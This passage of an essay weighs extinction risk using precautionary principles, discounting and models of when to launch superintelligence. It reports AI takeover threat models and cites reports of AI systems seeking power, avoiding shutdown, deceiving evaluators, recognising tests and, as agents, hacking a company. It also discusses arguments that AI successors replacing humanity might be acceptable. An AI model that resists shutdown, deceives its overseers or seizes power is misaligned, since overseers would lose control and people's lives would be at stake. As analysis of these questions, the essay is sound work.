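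Some versions of the precautionary principle go much further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They called for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even where cause and effect had not been fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposed an activity. Their version doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and doesn't mention cost.

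Sunstein objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong principle of this kind gives no guidance, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. A new medicine might damage some patients' hearts, but keeping it off the market might let others die of the disease it treats. If officials must avoid every step that could cause harm, they can neither approve the medicine nor ban it.

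He thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they worry more about a medicine's side effects than about the cures they miss without it. They tend to trust nature and distrust new technology. They also worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and pay little attention to others, such as heat waves.

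Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed two narrower principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Judge Richard Posner had already defended modest cuts in greenhouse gases in this way, arguing that they would make it cheaper to stop or slow global warming later if it turned out to be as bad as people feared.

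The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case outcomes that would be catastrophic. Sunstein gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

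Human extinction falls under both principles. The first two reasons for the catastrophic principle apply only when officials miscalculate expected losses or fail to act on them. Only the third reason, that the probabilities may be unknown, calls for a different way of choosing.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

One way to choose is maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein finds it appealing whenever nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and particularly important for regulators who face extremely bad ones.

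Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, whether or not that option can be undone. It therefore favours caution about extinction only because extinction is so bad. In the valley, the worst outcome is 60 if the official builds the dam now, 50 if she waits and 0 if she never builds. Under maximin, she should build at once, although building is the only choice she can't undo.

The usual objection to maximin is that it lets tiny risks decide everything. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person should take the bad job, however unlikely a crash is.

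Maximin is even less useful when the worst outcome is extinction. If every available policy carries some chance of extinction, they all have the same worst outcome, so maximin can't rank them. Under maximin, cutting the risk from 10% to 0.01% has no value because extinction is still possible, and all the value comes from removing the last 0.01%. This is an extreme form of the preference for zero discussed earlier. It would direct all the money to a danger that someone could eliminate, even if another danger was a thousand times as likely.

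Defenders can reserve maximin for cases in which the probabilities are unknown, but that leaves it little use, because officials can usually tell a one-in-ten danger from a one-in-a-billion danger and should use that knowledge when they have it. Shue's requirement that people understand how a disaster would come about is a more practical way to keep far-fetched risks from dominating decisions. Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst outcome sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

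### Irreversible losses on both sides

The objection that does most damage to any special rule for irreversible harm is also Sunstein's. There may be irreversible losses whatever one does.

Economists call an investment irreversible when the investor can't get the money back. By that standard, most spending on the environment is irreversible too. A country that replaces its coal plants can't recover the cost if climate change turns out to be mild, and if it replaces them with nuclear power, it takes on another risk of lasting harm. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning can therefore support delaying emissions cuts as well as delaying the logging of a forest. Fisher wrote that the conditions of the climate problem don't settle, in the abstract, whether to invest sooner or later.

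Some economists favoured waiting. In 2000, William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that very little would be lost by delaying emissions cuts for ten years. Thomas Schelling argued that future people will probably be much richer, so it makes little sense for poorer people today to pay for their problems. Sunstein thought waiting made sense only if little was lost by it, and concluded in 2008 that the irreversible losses from climate change justified the irreversible costs of cutting emissions. Irreversibility could not decide the matter because it applied to both the losses and the costs, so he relied on how large and how likely the losses were.

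The objection doesn't apply to extinction when delay loses only money, as was mostly the case at Tellico, because money can be earned again and a species can't be brought back. But it does apply when people die because of the delay. If a hospital below the valley lacks power and patients die during the year of the survey, their deaths are as final as the flooding of the valley. The same may be true of delaying a technology, including advanced AI, that could cure diseases.

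Suppose that delaying some technology will certainly cause a million deaths, while going ahead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. Going ahead then causes 800,000 deaths on average, so the equivalence view favors going ahead. On the further-loss view, extinction also involves a loss *L* beyond those deaths. If *L* is as bad as more than 2 billion deaths, delaying is better. Both choices risk permanent losses, and the views differ on how much worse extinction is than the deaths alone.

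Sunstein thinks option value explains concern about climate change better than concern about the loss of species. The main difficulty with the climate is that we don't yet know enough, though we will learn more over time. The forecasts he used in 2008 ranged from 1.8°C to 4.0°C of warming by 2100, and experts disagreed about how much harm a given rise would do. Governments can also tighten or relax their policies as they learn more. He thinks people mind the loss of a species mainly because it is unique.

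The snail darter shows why Rolston separates a species' option value from its final value. If chemists had proved that the fish contained nothing useful to medicine, its option value as a source of drugs would have fallen to zero, but Rolston would have objected to its extinction just as strongly. A species that nobody has studied can also have option value, as the House committee recognized when it considered the Endangered Species Act. Someone convinced that humanity has final value will think of human extinction as Rolston thinks of the extinction of a species, while someone unsure how the future will go is in a position closer to that of a government making climate policy.

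Flexibility isn't always worth having, either. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Sunstein notes that governments may likewise give something up to bind themselves against lobbying, short-sightedness or weakness of will. Congress more or less bound itself this way in 1973 with a rule against causing extinctions, but it weakened the rule within five months of learning what the rule would cost.

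### Does the risk of extinction make people impatient?

Waiting is attractive only to someone who cares about next year nearly as much as this year. If the official in the valley counted next year's benefits at less than 80% of their value, she would build now, because the 75 from waiting would be worth less to her than the 60 from building now. Growiec and Prettner argue that the danger of extinction encourages such impatience.

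Their starting point is that people discount later benefits because they may not live to enjoy them. Let *m* be a person's chance of dying in a given year from ordinary causes, and let *M* be the chance that humanity goes extinct that year. A selfish person expects to enjoy a benefit one year from now with probability

(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)

The two risks have the same effect, since it makes no difference to a selfish person whether she dies alone or with everyone else.

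Now suppose she cares about her descendants as much as herself. If the family's yearly birth rate is *b*, she multiplies next year's benefits by

(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*)

When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) equals 1 and only 1 − *M* is left. Her own mortality no longer makes her impatient, because her children can enjoy what she doesn't live to see. The risk of extinction still does, because extinction would kill her children too.

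The table shows what a benefit of 100 in fifty years' time is worth today under this model.

| Yearly risk of death, *m* | Yearly risk of extinction, *M* | Worth to a selfish person | Worth to someone who values a family of constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 58 | 95 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 35 | 95 |
| 1% | 1% | 37 | 61 |

Growiec and Prettner also consider the interests of a genetic line, for which children only partly offset a parent's death because each child carries only about half of that parent's genes. A known date of extinction affects discounting differently from a risk of extinction. If everyone knew that an asteroid would end humanity in exactly a century, benefits after that date would be worth nothing, but people would discount the years before it no more than usual, because they could be sure humanity would still exist.

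The paradox in their title follows from the last row of the table. When people come to believe that extinction is more likely, investments that pay off late lose value, including those in preventing extinction. People then spend less on prevention, which makes extinction even more likely.

Growiec and Prettner admit one exception. People who believe that a measure will lower the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception is very large, because people only pay for a measure against extinction if they think it might work. In the model, *M* is fixed and unaffected by anyone's choices, so the model can't by itself establish what changing *M* would be worth.

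The argument is more convincing about distant dangers. Suppose that spending 60 today would prevent a disaster fifty years from now that would cost 100. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, preventing the disaster is worth 95, so people should spend the 60. If they carry a 2% risk, preventing it is worth only 36, because humanity will probably be gone before the disaster can happen. But a high risk this year is no reason to neglect this year's danger, and Thorstad's woman with the dangerous weekend still has good reason to spend her money on surviving it.

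The model also simplifies by assuming that the risks stay the same every year, that a person's chance of dying doesn't rise with age, and that extinction is bad only because nobody consumes anything afterwards. Someone who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake has a reason to prevent extinction that the model leaves out.

Even if the mechanism is real, it is probably too weak to explain much of people's current behavior. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. The median American in the survey by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, which is only about 0.05% a year. If people neglect the danger, ordinary impatience must explain far more of that neglect than the fear that nobody will be left.

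## How much risk of extinction from AI would be worth accepting?

The region went without a dam for a year while the official waited for her wildlife survey. Delaying superintelligence could do far more harm if the technology would cure the diseases people are dying of now. But launching it might kill everyone. To weigh delaying against launching, we need to estimate that risk and decide whether extinction takes away anything besides the lives of those who die.

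### How likely do experts think it is?

The main fear is that people will lose control of AI. Whatever goal an AI system has, it can usually achieve more of it with extra money, computers or influence, and it can't achieve any of it if someone switches it off. A powerful enough system might therefore resist its operators and kill people who got in its way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), researchers have already seen AI systems seek power and avoid being shut down, and this summer about 700 OpenAI agents hacked another company while trying to solve a problem. In AFP's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell suggests that a future system could spread new pathogens or trick countries into nuclear war. He adds that this fear does not concern current systems.

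According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of a takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies or governments controlling AI. Other optimists expect people to fix problems as they appear, as they did with the Y2K computer bug. They also point out that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world.

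Several groups have surveyed experts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey of Nordic experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* covers a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a small survey by the trade publication Cybernews.

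| Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Half said 5% or more |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | How likely is AI to cause extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future? | From low to 60–80%; some thought nobody knows enough to say |
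| More than 270 international experts | Without more safeguards, how likely is AI to cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years? | 10% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | How plausible is it that a self-improving AI will be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat, 8% not at all |

None of these questions is about extinction alone. The first two include outcomes in which humanity survives but is disempowered, and the third would count a single very expensive cyberattack. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10%. He may have been thinking of another 2023 question, which had a median of 10% and asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to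 control AI. Because that question named only one route to the disaster, its median should have been below 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that questions framed this way inflate the danger.

Individual experts' estimates are no more precise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this is his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he thinks the risk from today's models is low. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% not unreasonable but said "nobody knows how to estimate it". The computing professor Hussein Abbass calls such percentages "absolutely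 unscientific".

A rough estimate may still be enough, depending on how much risk is acceptable. Almost every estimate above is well below a limit of 97%, but almost every one exceeds a limit of 1%.

### A gamble on 1,400 more years

The 97% figure comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom did much to make extinction an academic subject, usually by counting future generations, but here he counts only people now alive. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

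If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy, compared with never doing so, when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill her, but without it she has only months to live. He thinks Russian roulette is a bad comparison, because someone who refuses to play stays healthy, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day.

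Bostrom does not present the 97% as a recommendation, and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Accepting a 96% risk would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but it would also mean a 96% chance that everyone died at once.

The limit also falls quickly under less generous assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If people discounted future years of life by 3% a year, Bostrom's middle rate, 1,400 years would be worth less than twice as much as 40, and the limit would be 44%. Bostrom also admits that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately, even with a small bonus added. Someone who refuses that bet cares about more than their average years of life, and Bostrom's later models allow for this.

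### Wealth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones had already studied a similar choice in a 2024 article, *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. As Bostrom summarises the results, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, and people should tolerate far more risk if the AI also makes them live longer.

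A simpler gamble, with illustrative numbers rather than Jones's, shows why. Suppose AI will either make everyone 55 times richer or kill them all, and that a year of life at today's income is worth six times what people spend in it. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's.

- If every doubling of income is worth as much as the last, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*. Being 55 times richer raises this from 6 to 10, so people should accept a risk of up to 40%.
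- If the benefits level off, a year might be worth 7 − 1/*c*. However rich people become, it is never worth more than 7, so they should never accept a risk above one in seven.

Someone whose benefits level off like this should still accept a 57% risk if the AI also doubled the length of her life. People who can already buy whatever they want may still want more time. In a 2016 article, Jones reached the related conclusion that safety can be a luxury good. As societies grow richer, it can make sense to give up some growth to protect lives. The case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends much more on the promise of longer life than on wealth.

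### When to launch

In practice nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Safety research may reduce the risk each year, though some people will die before the launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, a fixed share of the remaining risk disappears every year. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *r* be the rate at which the risk declines. Rearranging his formula shows that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

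(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The table applies this to his death rates, which are 2.5% a year before the launch and about 0.07% after it.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
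| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow and very fast progress are both reasons to launch early, the first because waiting achieves little and the second because the work is soon done. The waits are fairly short, but some of the risks at launch are enormous. With progress of 5% a year, people should launch when the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in three.

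Part of this impatience comes from a simplification. A death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, because most people alive are not yet old. With that rate in the formula and progress of 5% a year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 12%, not 32%. (The figure would rise again as today's population aged.)

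Discounting the future usually favours a later launch, because distant centuries count for less while dying soon still counts almost fully. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier one, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom also expects safety to improve at an uneven pace. Researchers now have to work on weaker systems than the one they are worried about. Once they have that system in a controlled setting, he expects several months of very rapid progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly, then pausing before release, usually for months or a few years.

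During the pause, researchers could run tests. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing any given test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If nothing changes between tests, a system with an 80% risk passes three in a row less than 1% of the time, so tests catch the worst systems. But a system with a 20% risk passes all three about half the time, and one with a 10% risk about three-quarters of the time, so three passes do little to distinguish between them.

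### Adding humanity's future

So far only people now alive have counted. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work, but one extra term in his condition is enough to see how much depends on this choice. The calculation is not his. Let *F* now be the value of humanity's future after today's people, measured in life-years for each person now alive, and suppose it is the same whenever humanity survives. Launching is then better than never launching if

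(1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*

which means that *x* must be below

1,360/(1,400 + *F*)

| *F* | Highest acceptable risk | What would give this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | Only people now alive count |
| 875 | 60% | The million-year future from Parfit's comparison, with each later life counting a thousandth as much as a present one |
| 12,600 | 10% | 12,600 more years with 8 billion people alive |
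| 134,600 | 1% | 134,600 more years with 8 billion people alive |
| 875,000 | 0.16% | The million-year future counted in full, with lives of 70 years |

The limit falls because people would lose *F* if the launch killed everyone but would gain none of it by launching. *F* can include value other than future happiness. Someone who agrees with Frick that humanity has final value could include that value in *F*, if they are willing to put a number on it. On the pro-extinction view, *F* is negative. If it is −40, there is no limit on the acceptable risk, because even certain extinction would be as good as never launching.

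Each row of the table reflects a view one can reasonably hold, so anyone who offers a single acceptable risk of extinction has taken a side in a dispute about population ethics. Hubinger's 10% would be far below the limit if only people now alive count, but ten times too high if we also count the people who would live over another 134,600 years at today's population.

The calculation assumes that humanity is otherwise safe. If other dangers have a 10% chance of ending humanity without superintelligence, and a successful launch would remove them, the limit rises from 1% to 11% with *F* at 134,600. Superintelligence might also make the future longer or happier, which would raise the limit. Or it might leave people alive under a permanent AI dictatorship, which the condition doesn't count as a loss.

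But these limits are for launching now or never, and a later launch could remove the other dangers too. When *F* is very large, it makes sense to keep waiting as long as a year of safety work increases the chance of a safe launch by more than the year's other dangers reduce it. Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom cites, has a rule of this kind. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its level each year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. Counting only present people, and using Bostrom's death rates, the best choice is to wait 9 years and launch at a risk of 32%. If the future matters far more than present lives, the best choice is to wait about 64 years and launch at about 2%, by which time most people now alive would have died.

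### Whose operation is it?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* could also be the share of humanity expected to die. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, chosen by lottery, and gave the rest 1,400 years of life would then be as good as one with a 96% chance of killing everyone. Readers have objected that the lottery would plainly be monstrous. On a further-loss view the gamble is even worse, because the lottery would leave 320 million survivors who could carry on humanity, while the gamble would probably leave none. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same. That is a good reason to condemn the lottery, but it doesn't make the gamble acceptable.

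The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to present people a "deniability clause". He fears that officials will take Bostrom's paper as advice, while Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. He also doubts that the paper reflects what present people want. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000.

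Some participants in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argue that people now alive want their children to live and humanity to continue, so even a theory that considers only present people should count those wishes. One of them credits this point to Jan Kulveit. Other participants doubt that the wishes are strong, because birth rates are falling and most people in the survey by Schubert and colleagues did not find extinction uniquely bad. In the same discussion, Bostrom says that governments act more like servants of their current citizens than of everyone who might ever live.

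How much these wishes matter depends on the model's other assumptions. Suppose everyone values humanity's survival after them as much as the life they would have left without superintelligence. This lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 94% when 1,400 years count in full, but from 44% to 28% when future years are discounted by 3%.

Häggström's more basic objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and in the surgery analogy the patient is everyone, including young children, who can't consent. Häggström accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Even that would be unusual by medical standards, because a majority of patients on a ward can't authorise surgery on the others.

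Bostrom points out that patients would also disagree about timing. An 85-year-old with heart failure may have little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. If the world waits, the older person dies without having agreed to the delay. But a doctor does not normally need a patient's consent to withhold an operation that would endanger everyone else in the hospital.

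Nobody has held the vote Häggström wants. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it. These answers make it hard to claim that the public has agreed to go as fast as possible, but they don't establish what risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for much longer lives, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

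### Only one chance?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. International Business Times gives part of their reasoning. Engineers grow neural networks through training and can't inspect the plans inside them, and goals set in training may not last once a system can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument from irreversibility:

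1. People usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Early aeroplanes crashed, and engineers changed the designs.
2. An AI too weak to overpower humanity can fail without killing everyone, so engineers can learn how to control systems of that kind by trial and error.
3. The first AI strong enough to overpower humanity will have options that no earlier system had, so methods that worked before may fail.
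4. If they do fail, nobody will be left to improve them.

This argument doesn't depend on *F*, and someone with an equivalence view could accept all of it. Here irreversibility makes extinction more likely, because it prevents people from learning, whether or not it also makes extinction worse.

Optimists reply that weaker systems will give warnings in time. The agents that attacked another company this summer caused a scandal but not a catastrophe, and OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August before resuming under tighter controls. If AI becomes more powerful in small steps, the first system able to overpower humanity may differ little from one that engineers already know how to control. The Los Angeles Times adds that people have so far dealt with nuclear power, population growth and computer hackers without the disasters that some had predicted.

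That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because humanity could only have compiled it by surviving. It would contain no fatal failures even if they were common. The warnings from AI are better evidence because they concern the technology in question, but they help only if the fatal failure would resemble the earlier ones. A system that grabs resources clumsily reveals a problem that engineers can study, while one that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over keeps the problem hidden. Häggström cites growing evidence that models are beginning to recognise when they are being tested, and TVW mentions reports of models trying to deceive their evaluators. Researchers have caught at least some of these attempts, which supports the optimists for now.

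The disagreement is therefore mainly about the third step. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if the change from weak to dangerous systems is abrupt, or if the dangerous systems are good at hiding their intentions. Their critics' argument holds only if the change is gradual and visible, and if companies act on what they see. According to Financial Express, Hubinger says researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making sure it does what people intend. Without such a plan, researchers could make only limited use of a warning.

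### Does a pause keep the choice open?

A pause resembles the official's decision to wait for the survey. People who delay superintelligence can still launch it later, but they can't take back a launch that kills everyone. As with the dam, keeping the choice open is valuable only if they learn something during the delay, and delaying has downsides.

The greatest loss from a pause would be the lives that superintelligence could have saved. If it would have prevented all 62 million of a year's deaths, then on the equivalence view a year's pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. With *F* at 134,600, the reduction needs to be only one part in 12,500, plus the risk of extinction from other sources during that year. Both thresholds are probably too high, because even an excellent new medicine has to go through clinical trials and reach patients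 around the world, so launching superintelligence a year earlier would not save everyone who died during that year.

Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could do harm:

- It might come too early, achieve nothing, and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Development might move to military programmes or less cooperative countries.
- Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden leap once the pause ends.
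- Governments might create powerful machinery to enforce it, which could drift towards totalitarianism.
- A temporary halt might turn into a permanent ban.

Some of this harm is easier to repair than the rest. People could regain trust after a false alarm, but a worldwide dictatorship that never fell would itself be an existential catastrophe. A later government could lift a permanent ban, but Bostrom suggests that none might, because if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each generation of leaders will postpone the launch in turn.

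The kind of pause matters too. A company with a technological lead could use some of it for extra safety work. That pause would end by itself when a rival caught up, so there is little danger of it lasting too long, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. An international ban with inspections could give researchers as much time as they need, but it would be harder to end and so might last too long.

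In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for making the danger a global priority but did not ask anyone to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,000 tech employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to AI companies in August urging a pause, and later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a regulator has set safety rules. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the Playtech article's survey wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

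The July proposal was for a coordinated slowdown because waiting preserves an option only for someone who controls the decision. The official can keep her valley wild because nobody else can dam it. If one AI company stops while its rivals continue, it gives up its influence over the launch without preserving humanity's choice. Anthropic made this argument earlier in 2026, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. President Trump makes a similar argument about countries, opposing a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. That would answer Trump's objection only if each side could trust the inspections and neither had a large data centre hidden from the other.

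## Would it matter if AI systems outlived us, or if we survived without control?

The calculations about when to launch superintelligence assumed that nothing of value would follow if it killed everyone. That assumption is fair for an asteroid, but an AI capable of killing everyone would probably still be running afterward. It might go on building power stations, proving theorems and sending probes to other stars for millions of years. If it also had experiences, and some of them were good, the future would still contain something of value.

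At least four outcomes are worth comparing.

| Outcome | People alive at the time | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Shared future | They live well | People and AI systems flourish together, and people keep a real say |
| Conscious successors | AI kills them | AI systems have experiences worth having |
| Unconscious successors | AI kills them | Machines keep working, but nobody experiences anything |
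| Survival without control | They live, perhaps comfortably | People go on having children but can never regain influence over their future |

Humans go extinct in both outcomes with successors, since "descendants" here means biological offspring. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction would therefore prefer survival without control to either. Someone who cares only about how much happiness the future contains might think that conscious successors are nearly as good as the shared future, and that unconscious successors are no better than the asteroid.

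### Barnett's argument about delay

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett predicts in a series of forum posts (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*) that unaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. He thinks this would make a common argument for slowing AI down mistaken.

According to that argument, extinction would destroy all future value, so lowering its probability even slightly matters more than getting the benefits of AI a few years sooner. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid but not for AI, because AI systems could carry on civilisation without us. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, has no reason to care whether humans or machines enjoy it. In the earlier notation, *D* still includes the deaths of 8 billion people, but *L* may be small.

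Barnett still thinks everyone dying would be a devastating tragedy, and he doesn't want an AI to replace him. He denies only that the loss would be astronomically larger than the deaths. He compares replacement by AI to the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone now alive dies and leaves the world to people with different values. Critics reply that children share their parents' biology and much of their culture, so most of what the parents care about survives. They doubt that it would survive in an AI. Barnett answers that human training data will shape the values of AI systems too.

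If most of the far future's value is safe either way, delaying AI mainly affects people now alive, who could lose a lot by waiting. Barnett supposes that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause, for a total of 680 million, or roughly 8% of the population. The pause would save only 1% of the population on average. He grants that waiting makes sense for anyone who thinks extinction is likely.

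But as with Bostrom's figures, superintelligence would not have saved everyone who died during a pause. If it would have prevented only one in ten of these deaths, the pause would prevent slightly more deaths than it caused, even if we place no value on future generations.

### How good would the successors have to be?

The rest of Barnett's argument depends on how an AI civilisation's future would compare with ours. The earlier condition for launching superintelligence now, as opposed to never, can include this. Let *a* be the value of the successors' future as a share of *F*, the value of humanity's own future. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then

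1,360/(1,400 + (1 − *a*)*F*)

With *F* at 134,600, the limit is 1% if the successors' future is worth nothing and 97% if it is worth as much as ours. Most of the rise comes when their future is worth nearly as much as ours. The limit is only 2% if their future is worth half as much, 9% if nine-tenths as much, and about 50% if 99% as much.

So it is not enough for Barnett to show that AI successors might well be conscious. If their future is equally likely to be as good as ours or worthless, *a* averages 0.5 and the limit is 2%. He replies that an AI civilisation could also be better than a human one, and that we know too little to assume it would be worse. On that view *a* might average 1 or more, but if the average is even slightly above 1, the formula makes certain extinction better than never launching. Barnett can resist that conclusion because he isn't purely a utilitarian and also cares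 about his family, his friends and other people now alive.

### Would there be anyone to benefit?

A system can pursue goals without feeling anything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, and nobody thinks it feels pleasure in doing so. Barnett expects future AI systems to be very different from thermostats, because companies have strong economic reasons to build agents that plan and have complicated preferences. He is also sympathetic to functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. But functionalism doesn't imply that every capable system is conscious, since a system might do the same work as a conscious one in a different way.

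Barnett also thinks satisfying a preference can be good in itself, which makes consciousness less important to his argument. Someone who values only experiences will disagree. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he concedes that alignment research would be clearly valuable on that view if it made future beings more likely to be conscious, but he asks its supporters to prove the connection rather than assume it.

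It is fair to ask for proof about machine consciousness, but irreversibility gives us a reason to be careful before we have it. If people stay in charge, they can still make machines that have good lives once they learn how, whereas if unconscious machines replace us, there may be nobody left to notice the mistake or want to correct it. Waiting therefore has option value, but only if people can learn something about machine consciousness while they wait, and it doesn't help those who die in the meantime.

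The successors might also be conscious and miserable. Barnett accepts that preventing immense suffering could be a good utilitarian reason to delay AI, but he thinks advocates of a pause rarely make that case.

### What a takeover reveals about the AI

Even if AI systems would on average be decent successors, the ones that killed us probably wouldn't be. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that an AI that decides to seize power is probably less moral than most, and that a takeover would suggest that attempts to align it had completely failed.

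An AI that took over could still have some good values. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that developers might have given it some of the values they wanted but failed to make it averse to grabbing power. If the realistic alternative to rule by an AI were a human dictator who had used AI to take over the world, humanity's survival would not guarantee good values either.

In a separate article, Forethought sets out a more optimistic case for handing decisions over to AI systems that are willing to revise their values after careful reflection. Such systems might make much better decisions than we do, while permanently fixing something like our present values could lose almost all of the value the future might have had. This argument supports the hope that a future run by AI could be good. But people would choose this handover, presumably after checking the systems, so the argument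 gives little reason to expect a good future from an AI that has just killed everybody.

### An attachment to humans

People who think humanity has value of its own will not see conscious successors as a substitute for it, however happy those successors are. Barnett thinks many people who want to delay AI rely on this preference while believing they are only counting welfare. He compares it to a nationalist's willingness to put the nation's survival above its citizens' welfare, but he does not call it irrational.

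To test the preference, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone lives through two hellish years and dies painfully, and completely different humans take over. He suspects most people would choose the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

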